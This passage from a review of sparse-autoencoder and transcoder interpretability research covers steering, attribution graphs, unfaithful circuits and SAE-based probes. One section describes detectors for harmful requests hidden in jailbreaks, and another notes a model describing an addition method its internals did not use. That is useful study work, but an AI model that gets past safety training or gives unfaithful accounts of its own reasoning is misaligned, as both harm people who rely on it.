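Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over the older method, but they got this figure by subtracting the older method's percentage gain over no selection from the new method's. In their table, the new method's scores are 13 to 41% higher than the older method's. These scores are still far below 2, and the comparison is only among SAEs, not with simpler ways of controlling a model.

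After selection, $\tau$ fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is a poor guide to which SAEs have the best steering latents. But the label score still described the whole SAE rather than the selected latents, so the result doesn't show that a well-labelled latent steers no better than a badly labelled one. Choosing the best-steering group of latents from each SAE also adds some luck to the steering scores, which would weaken any correlation.

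### What the weights show about a latent

Labels describe when a latent is active, but its effect depends on which later weights read its direction. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, therefore work out a latent's likely role directly from the weights, without running any text through the model:

- Comparing the encoder's direction with the model's token embeddings shows which input tokens tend to activate the latent.
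- Multiplying the decoder's direction by the matrix that produces the model's output scores shows which next tokens the latent promotes. One latent in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice" and "cold".
- Multiplying the decoder's direction by the next layer's attention weights shows whether the latent changes what a position looks for, or how much attention the position attracts.

By Liu and Deng's criteria, about 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B promote a coherent group of tokens. These percentages depend on cutoffs that they set after inspecting examples, but the pattern across layers was stable when they varied the cutoffs. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early latents promote a coherent group, and many instead recognise particular input tokens. In the last layer, over half promote a coherent group.

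Liu and Deng tested these predictions by ablation. They paired each token-promoting latent with another latent that was active at the same position and wrote an equally large vector. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the token-promoting latent changed its top token's score more than removing the other latent did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the token-promoting latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

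The tests also supported the predictions about attention. According to the weights, some latents make a position focus on very few targets. Removing one of these changed the attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a matched latent. For latents predicted to attract attention, the ratio ranged from 9 to 37. A latent can therefore have a real function that no list of tokens would reveal. But these tests used the text on which each latent was most active, and they measured a token score or an attention pattern rather than task performance.

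### One latent, many effects

A latent always writes in the same direction, but later layers can turn that into different outputs. Hoang and colleagues measured how much the effects vary, using three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They looked at value-like latents and at latents they call pointer-like, which are active on at least 90% of examples in a task where the answer depends on the prompt. In one such task, a prompt might say that "produce" and "smell" together mean "find", and the model has to answer "find" when both words appear in a new list. The value-like latents come from RAVEL, the editing test described earlier, and help change which country the model assigns to a city.

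The model's accuracy depends on the pointer-like latents as a group. On the word-code task, removing nine such latents from the TopK SAE while keeping the reconstruction error lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Removing the pointer-like latents lowered accuracy more than removing the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though in one combination it fell by only 4.3 percentage points.

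Hoang and colleagues then removed one latent at a time, in up to 64 contexts each, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a latent had one fixed effect, these changes would point in roughly the same direction. This was true of only 3 of the 239 pointer-like latents. Among value-like latents with enough data, it was true of 5 of 7,715 in the ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in the TopK SAE and 6 of 1,750 in the Matryoshka SAE. Between 14% and 36% of the value-like latents had effects that mostly stayed within a few directions. Most of the rest had effects that were diffuse or fitted no pattern.

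This makes sense for a latent that helps with copying, since it has to promote "apple" after one prompt and "car" after another, which no fixed steering direction could do. For value-like latents, the test may be too strict. A latent that reliably promotes "France" could still fail if its effects on other tokens depend on the sentence. The result is therefore compatible with that of Liu and Deng, who measured only the token that each latent should affect most.

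### From an effect to a mechanism

A successful intervention establishes that a certain change to the activation causes a certain change in the output, on the inputs tested. This may be enough for someone who wants to control the model. To claim that the unmodified model reaches its answer in this way, one needs to know that the latent changes naturally when the concept does, and that the effect travels through the proposed route. For a "positive sentiment" latent, the stronger evidence that Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for could include these tests:

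- Rewrite a review so that only its sentiment changes, and check that the latent's value changes too.
- Copy the latent's value from one version to the other, keeping the error, and check that the verdict changes while answers to unrelated questions do not.
- Repeat the copy while holding the components that supposedly read the latent at their original values. If the verdict still changes, the effect has another route.
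- If removing the latent has no effect, remove the suspected backups as well before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

The residual-stream direction for the order of names comes close to this standard because earlier research had already identified the attention heads that write this information and those that read it. For latents without such earlier research, researchers have to trace the connections themselves. To support a claim about a whole circuit, they need to check the connections between its latents in a similar way.

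## Can circuits built from sparse features show how the model reaches an answer?

A circuit is a set of components and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. When the components are latents, the circuit is a proposed sequence of steps in which one latent activates another, which raises the score of the word the model writes. The best-known method for finding such circuits, which Anthropic published in March 2025, traces them through a sparse imitation of the model. Each circuit is therefore a hypothesis about the model that researchers have to test separately.

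### From states to computations

Suppose we have one SAE for the activations that enter an MLP and another for those that leave it, and we want to know how a latent in the first affects a latent in the second. The effect passes through the MLP's neurons. Say one neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1.5)$, and two latents each add 1 to $x$, which is otherwise 0. Either latent alone leaves the output at 0, but together they raise it to 0.5, so the effect of each latent depends on whether the other is active. A real latent acts through thousands of such neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, warn that circuits traced through MLP neurons either become unmanageably large or fail to separate what the MLP does on one input from what it does in general.

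A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output directly from its input $x$:

$$z = f(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat y = D z + b_d, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat y \rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}.$$

In a transcoder, the nonlinear step happens inside the latents, so a connection from one latent to the next doesn't have to pass through neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as SAEs. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead keeps an SAE on each side of the MLP and trains the two SAEs to have few connections between them.

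In one test with a known answer, transcoders scored better than SAEs on every metric, at every sparsity level and with every sparsity method tried. The test, from *Sparse Transformer* (2026), uses a model whose MLP outputs are always sums of a few vectors from a fixed list. The transcoder did better even though its task seems harder, since it must predict these outputs without seeing them, while an SAE receives them directly.

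A transcoder is itself a mechanism, so it can produce the right outputs through steps the model doesn't use. An SAE may describe an activation awkwardly even when it reconstructs it well, but it doesn't carry this risk because it doesn't represent how the model computed the activation. Olah admits underestimating this difference when researchers first switched to transcoders.

### Building the replacement model

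A separate transcoder for each layer tends to produce long, repetitive circuits, because later MLPs often amplify what earlier ones wrote. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path seven steps long in which every latent stood for Copenhagen. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

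$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} D^{\ell' \to \ell} z^{\ell'},$$

where $z^{\ell'}$ holds the latents that read at layer $\ell'$, and $D^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions they write at layer $\ell$. A single Copenhagen latent can then do the work of the whole chain.

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output swapped for the CLT's prediction. Attention works as before. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later latents, so the errors can accumulate.

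To study one prompt, researchers build a more exact version, called the local replacement model, in three steps:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each token position reads from each other position. They then hold these patterns fixed.
2. They also fix the divisors that the model uses to rescale activations before each component reads them.
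3. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction, as a constant.

The local replacement model gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt. The third step guarantees this even for a bad CLT, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

### Drawing and pruning the graph

With attention and the divisors fixed, everything between one latent and the next is linear. If the source latent $s$ has activity $a_s$, its direct contribution to a later latent $t$ is

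$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error constants and the candidate next tokens. The edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold is applied.

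A small graph with invented numbers shows how researchers measure influence. The score for "Austin" receives 6 from a "Texas" latent, 3 from the token "capital" and 1 from an error node. The "Texas" latent receives 3 from the token "Dallas" and 1 from another error node. Dividing each input by the total its target receives gives "Texas" a 60% share of the "Austin" score, and "Dallas" a 75% share of "Texas". The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is therefore $0.75 \times 0.60 = 0.45$. "Capital" has an influence of 0.30, and the two error nodes have a combined influence of $0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.60 = 0.25$. The replacement score is the share of influence we can trace back to the prompt, which here is 75%.

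For larger graphs, let $A$ be the matrix of these shares. The sum over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The calculation uses absolute values, so a latent that suppresses the answer can count as much as one that promotes it.

Full graphs can have millions of edges. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. On one prompt about an invented acronym, the 80% cutoff left 55 nodes, while a 95% cutoff left 236.

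Researchers then group related latents by hand into "supernodes", such as one made of three latents that respond to "digital" in different contexts. They do this because individual latents are often narrower than the concepts of interest. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no single latent was active on all twelve. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic grouping method that worked well enough in all their cases. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the manual work.

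### How closely does the replacement match the model?

The fairest test of the CLT's accuracy uses the ordinary replacement model, without the added errors. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, about 88 of which were active per token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on about 50% of prompts, and per-layer transcoders did worse.

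In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that store facts from conversations and retrieve them later. They report much higher agreement, 97.3% to 98.7%, but their test was very different.

| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 18-layer research model | Four Qwen-3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters |
| Replacement | One cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
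| Prompts | Varied text; only tokens the model predicted correctly with under 80% confidence | Fixed templates for three memory tasks |
| Same top token | About 50% | 97.3 to 98.7% |

In one of the memory tasks, the prompt ends partway through a structured answer, and the model has to continue with "ADD", "UPDATE", "DELETE" or "NONE". Many transcoder errors would not change which of the four words the model picks. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, removed the easy tokens from their test. A replacement model that agrees with the original on 99% of easy tokens and 50% of hard ones would score 50% on hard tokens alone but 89% on text where four tokens in five are easy. The gap between the published figures therefore does not show that the newer transcoders are better.

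The usefulness of the graphs is also separate from the accuracy of the replacement. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published case studies come from that quarter.

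### Factual recall in two steps

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It could reach this answer by first identifying the state as Texas or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, and the attribution graph contains both routes. In the first, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for naming a capital to promote "Austin". In the second, the Dallas latents promote "Austin" more directly.

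Lindsey and colleagues finalized the labels and groups, then tested the two-step route by changing latents in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents found on a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

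The swap is strong evidence because a mere association between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this test reduces the dependence on the substitute but doesn't remove it. The latents belong to the substitute, but the answer comes from the original model, so a badly wrong substitute would tend to predict effects that don't appear. The swap also doesn't measure how much of the unedited answer comes from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut.

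### Addition by parallel routes

For "36+59=", the graph shows two main routes that together give 95. One estimates the size of the answer, with latents for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 and for a sum near 92. The other determines the last digit, with a latent that is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers that end in 5.

The intermediate latent for "6 and 9" has a mathematical explanation. Before its threshold, a latent's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Call this input $p(x, y)$. Then

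$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4).$$

A latent that is active on both $1+4$ and $2+3$ must also be active on $1+3$ or $2+4$, neither of which equals 5, so no latent can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model first needs latents that respond to particular combinations, as in a memorised addition table.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the last-digit route weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The final 8 matches the last digit of 9 plus 9, but they caution against giving this match much weight, because suppressing the 9 produced 91 instead of the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest.

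A more convincing check uses academic citations, a different kind of text in which the "6 and 9" latent is also active. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model can predict the year 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. Replacing the latent with the one for "9 and 9" changed the prediction to 1998, which ends in the same digit as $9 + 9 = 18$. However, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described adding the ones and carrying the 1, a procedure that did not appear in the graph for its original answer.

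### Planning a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku writes one word at a time, but it sometimes represents possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse, rather than finding one only at the end. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Suppressing "rabbit" and promoting another word at the line break changed how the line ended, while the same edit at other positions had no effect. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The graph for "like" included the "rabbit" latents, and suppressing them produced a different lead-up that suited "habit". When Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found latents for planned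 words in only about half the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the CLT may lack latents for some planned words.

A later experiment supports this result without using transcoders. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder turns an activation into an English description and then back into an activation. According to Šekrst and Geld, Anthropic's researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and added the resulting change to the activation. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time.

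### Does the same planning occur in other models?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the representation also causes the model to write earlier text that fits the word. Predicting the word with a probe is not enough to show planning. For example, a probe could probably predict many later numbers in the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the model can produce each one without planning.

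The first test used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" before "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when needed. Its graphs contained latents for the planned noun, which activated latents for the right article. Ablating the noun latents made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five made it more likely on examples where the model had failed. Both edits had almost no effect when the right article was "a", which the models chose by default.

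Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits with all the other latents frozen to test whether the noun latents promoted "an" directly, just because the directions for "accountant" and "an" overlap. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence must have passed through the intermediate latents.

The result was different for rhyming couplets, where the models showed some forward planning but no clear backward planning. The researchers suppressed the latents for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a new one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. Without steering, they rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. To test for backward planning, the researchers compared the words leading up to the rhyme in lines generated with and without this steering. Words that prepared for the new rhyme should have made it easier to reach,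 but the steered model produced it about equally often after either set of words.

These results are compatible with those for Claude, because the models differ and the Qwen edits promoted sounds such as "-ayed" rather than particular words. A sound leaves many possible endings, so the model has less to prepare for. But in a minority of couplets, the larger Qwen models had latents for a particular upcoming word, and steering with these sometimes produced a fitting phrase, such as "in the night".

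The position where the model stores the rhyme also varies between models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a latent in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". It is active on the last word of a couplet's first line and at the line break that follows, and steering at either position can change the rhyme. A similar latent in Llama 3.1 8B is not noticeably active at the line break, and steering there doesn't change the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests where a plan is used by replacing the hidden state at one position with the one from a run aimed at a different rhyme, then checking whether the ending changes.

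### How well did edits match the graphs?

The case studies test a few important routes. Ameisen and colleagues also compared graphs and edits more systematically on 20 prompts, ablating every latent in the graph and measuring how much later latents changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

Some of this agreement comes from the design of the test. When researchers change a latent, they keep the attention patterns fixed. They also hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, then let the model run normally. Inside the fixed range, a direct connection from one latent to another works almost exactly the same way in the original model as in the graph. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will therefore weaken B almost automatically. The meaningful test is whether C weakens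 too, so Lindsey and colleagues consider the model's final output the most important check.

Another test compared the effects of the same change on the local replacement model and the original model. One layer after the change, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged further with each layer, especially in size. The largest CLTs were slightly less faithful than smaller ones by this measure, even though they reconstructed MLP outputs better.

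In the case studies, researchers usually changed groups of latents together, chose the layer with the largest effect and often pushed activations well below zero. These tests can confirm the rough direction of an effect, but they are weak evidence for the exact strengths in the graph.

### Why did the model look there?

Attribution graphs show what attention heads carry from one position to another, but not why a head attended to the earlier position. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". Models typically have attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the answer "Sally", but it omits how the model matched the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the reason for the answer.

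The gap matters more in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph attributes the answer "B" to a latent for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation found latents for correct answers that influence the model's attention, but the researchers could only speculate about most of the mechanism.

Explaining attention is harder because it depends on pairs of latents, one at the query position and one at the key position. If each position has 100 active latents, a single head has 10,000 latent pairs to consider for just one pair of positions.

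The graphs also show only active latents, but the model may give an answer because a latent is inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" latents switch off when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, we need to know why those latents were off. Researchers found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the fictional "Michael Batkin". Reconstruction errors can also hide causes. When a request for malware contained words with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so researchers could not trace the model's refusal.

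### A transcoder that memorises what the model did not

Olah's absolute-value example, mentioned earlier, shows how sparsity can produce a false mechanism. The original network treats each input entry separately:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On ordinary random data, a transcoder learns the same two latents for each entry. When the training data often repeat the input $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \ldots)$, it also learns a latent for that whole input, such as

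$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2),$$

which outputs exactly $p$ when the input is $p$. The latents for the three separate entries then shift so that they are inactive on this input. In Olah's experiments, memorisation depended on the product of two settings, the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty. Real training text also contains repeated passages, such as software licences. A language model may truly have memorised those, so a latent for one of them could be right or wrong.

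A small change to one entry of $p$ changes one of the network's outputs but all three of the false latent's. The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input, captures this difference. For the first three entries at $p$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

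Olah's remedy, called Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between these tables to the training loss. Here the difference is 6, although the output error at $p$ is zero. Computing whole Jacobians for a language model would be far too expensive. But if $v$ is a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (J_{\text{network}} - J_{\text{transcoder}})\,v \rVert^2 = \lVert J_{\text{network}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2,$$

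so training can compare the effects of random small changes instead.

In the toy model, matching the original model's Jacobian removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the three entries remained slightly inaccurate. A transcoder might also improve the match artificially by adding barely active latents with large weights, which change the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the original model uses superposition, its Jacobian includes small effects from features that share neurons with the active one, and a clean description should leave those out.

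In practice, the match between the Jacobians of transcoders and those of MLPs is far from perfect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured their cosine similarity for six public Gemma 3 transcoders. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than sparse sets of the MLPs' own neurons. Nearly all of the transcoders' agreement with the MLPs came from latents that closely resembled single neurons.

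### How two steps become one

A CLT can also go wrong by skipping a step that the model performs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a hand-built network that computes $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$, which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Each input is $+1$ or $-1$. The first layer has four neurons:

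$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer combines the results in a single neuron,

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1),$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

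The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but it used only eight first-layer latents and none in the second layer. Four of the eight detected the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. Per-layer transcoders, which cannot write to later layers, learned both steps.

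One such shortcut uses four latents that always add up to $i$. The first, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, is 1 on the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and 0 on the other 15. The other three are similar but have different signs, and they cover the remaining true cases. The shortcut and the network differ when we intervene. On the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, setting $e$ to 0 changes the network's answer to $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$, but the shortcut still gives 1 because its latents depend only on $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

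The sparsity penalty favours such shortcuts. Anthropic's version charges each active latent

$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\,\lVert D_i \rVert\, z_i\big),$$

where $D_i$ joins the latent's directions for all layers into one long vector. Suppose a latent writes to one layer and $c\,\lVert D_i \rVert\, z_i = 1$, so it costs $0.76\lambda$. Writing an equally long vector to a second layer multiplies the length of $D_i$ by $\sqrt 2$ and raises the cost to $0.89\lambda$. A separate latent for the second layer would bring the total to $1.52\lambda$. Writing to ten layers costs about $1.00\lambda$ with one latent and $7.6\lambda$ with ten. In a TopK design, which only counts active latents, the extra directions cost nothing at all.

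### Do CLTs skip steps in language models?

Nobody has a list of the true steps in a language model's computation, so the evidence is indirect. For GPT-2 small, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders in similar ways. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's direct contribution to the answer came from latents in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, contributions built up steadily across layers.

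A CLT that worked as intended would also shift activity towards early layers, because it replaces a chain of repeated latents with the first one in the chain. These measurements are therefore consistent with both harmless merging of repeated latents and skipped steps. The Gemma comparison also used transcoders from two research groups, so differences in training may have contributed to the result.

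Another example uses the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, latents for lists of present-tense verbs helped predict "sell". These latents were active on 11 of 20 other texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and a similar edit worked on an invented licence. The CLT had no matching latents, and its graph connected the answer mainly to individual words in the prompt. The per-layer graph suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorisation, while the CLT graph suggests that it only memorised the text.

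The edits show that the model can use the verb information, so the CLT graph probably leaves something out. They don't prove that the rest of the per-layer graph is right, and the researchers acknowledge that it may include steps the model doesn't perform.

One commenter on an early account of this work thought the case study might show only that this CLT had missed one latent. The researchers replied that the loss encourages such omissions and that they were studying more cases. The same commenter asked why the steps matter if a one-layer CLT gives the right answer. Another commenter asked to see inputs on which the CLT's answers were wrong, and suggested trying values other than $+1$ and $-1$.

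That last test would not always work. The four-latent shortcut above matches the network for all values between $-1$ and $1$, including fractions, but it can fail outside that range. With $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 0$, the network gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0. A false circuit can therefore predict correctly over a wide range of inputs and still give the wrong result when someone edits an intermediate step, which matters to anyone who wants to use the circuit to change the model.

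The most direct fix is to penalize each layer's direction separately, so that a latent writing to ten layers is penalized about as much as ten latents. One commenter had tried something similar on CLTs for Qwen-3 and saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers. Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest jumps. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed the danger in their Copenhagen example, where the per-layer graph showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT graph was much easier to read but did not show this interaction.

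Crosscoders are a related type of dictionary that represents several layers with one set of latents. *fmxcoders* reports that, on average, only one or two layers determine whether a latent is active, even though the latents write to all layers with similar strength and so appear to capture features that span the model. Latents that depended on a single layer mostly detected surface patterns such as digits, while those that drew on several layers more often represented concepts such as US states. The paper's modified design makes the latents share weights across layers and randomly hides layers during training. These changes roughly doubled the measure of how well a latent combines information across layers, and reduced reconstruction error by 25 to 50% on four language models.

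## When do sparse features beat simpler methods at a practical task?

We can test a dictionary by whether it helps with a practical task, even though nobody can check it against a list of the model's true features. If latents match the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few of them should need fewer examples than one built from raw activations, and changing those latents should give precise control over the output. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake.

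Performance on practical tasks is limited evidence of whether SAEs recover the model's real concepts. Even a perfect dictionary would be little help in detecting harmful requests if the model has no compact concept of harm. And, as in the earlier sentiment example, an edit can be useful without revealing how the model works. Still, if SAEs came close to the model's real concepts, repeated losses on tasks that researchers chose because SAEs should do well on them would be surprising.

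### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of this kind, in which detectors had to recognise harmful requests to a chatbot. Some requests were wrapped in a jailbreak, which is text designed to bypass a model's safety training. The team trained the detectors on a set of 4,046 prompts that included four jailbreaks, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources that included two new ones. Both sets also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contains.

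The simpler method was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the entries in an activation. Because it uses so many entries, a probe can fit accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The researchers expected a detector limited to a few meaningful latents to avoid this problem and work better on new jailbreaks.

They found instead that the linear probe generalized better. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. Detectors using a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data, while those using about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

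Some of the missing information was in the reconstruction error. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on new ones. Smith and colleagues suggest other possible causes: harmful intent may depend on many concepts at once, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. Accidental patterns may also have their own latents, so using only a few latents would not stop a probe from relying on them.

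The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, though they expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations. In this project, an SAE helped expose a flaw in the dataset. A latent for question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because all the questions were in the harmless set. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe as well.

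### Results on 113 tasks

A single task might happen to suit probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They simulated a researcher who tries five standard methods on a model's activations, picks the one that does best on validation data, and measures it on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options. Any improvement would measure the practical value of having an SAE.

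With plenty of balanced data from Gemma-2-9B, the simulated researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Performance can fall because noisy validation scores sometimes lead the researcher to pick a worse method.

SAEs should have the best chance when the data are poor, because a dense probe then has trouble finding the right direction. The researchers therefore cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. They also tended to do worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

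In a separate post, Subhash and Josh, the paper's two lead authors, describe how promising results kept disappearing when they built stronger baselines. SAE probes won on only 2.2% of tasks when every method read the last token. They won on 19.6% when they could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text while the baselines still read only the last token. Against a baseline that could also combine information across tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

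*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compared single sparse latents with single existing coordinates of the representation. It selected the best latent and the best coordinate for each class on 600 texts, then tested them on another 1,200. The coordinates had a higher AUROC in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.1838. The two methods had different numbers of candidates to choose from, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of sparse training.

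### Prompting, probes and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. For steering, another language model scored the output from 0 to 2, as in the steering study described earlier.

One of the simplest alternatives to sparse features is difference in means. It averages the model's activations on texts that contain a concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and uses the result as a direction for that concept.

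| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Although the concepts came from the labels of the SAEs' own latents, those labels often didn't identify the best latent for detecting a concept. When Wu and colleagues used 144 labelled texts to choose the latent, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the SAEs' deficit came from the choice of latent. But anyone with labelled texts can also compute a difference in means, which needs no SAE and scored higher. Counting words did almost as well as the better latent, so many of the artificial texts must have been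 easy to tell apart.

Better feature selection did not improve steering. Linear probes were excellent at detecting concepts but steered even worse than SAE latents, so a direction that detects a concept may be a poor choice for making the model produce it. Prompting has an advantage at steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

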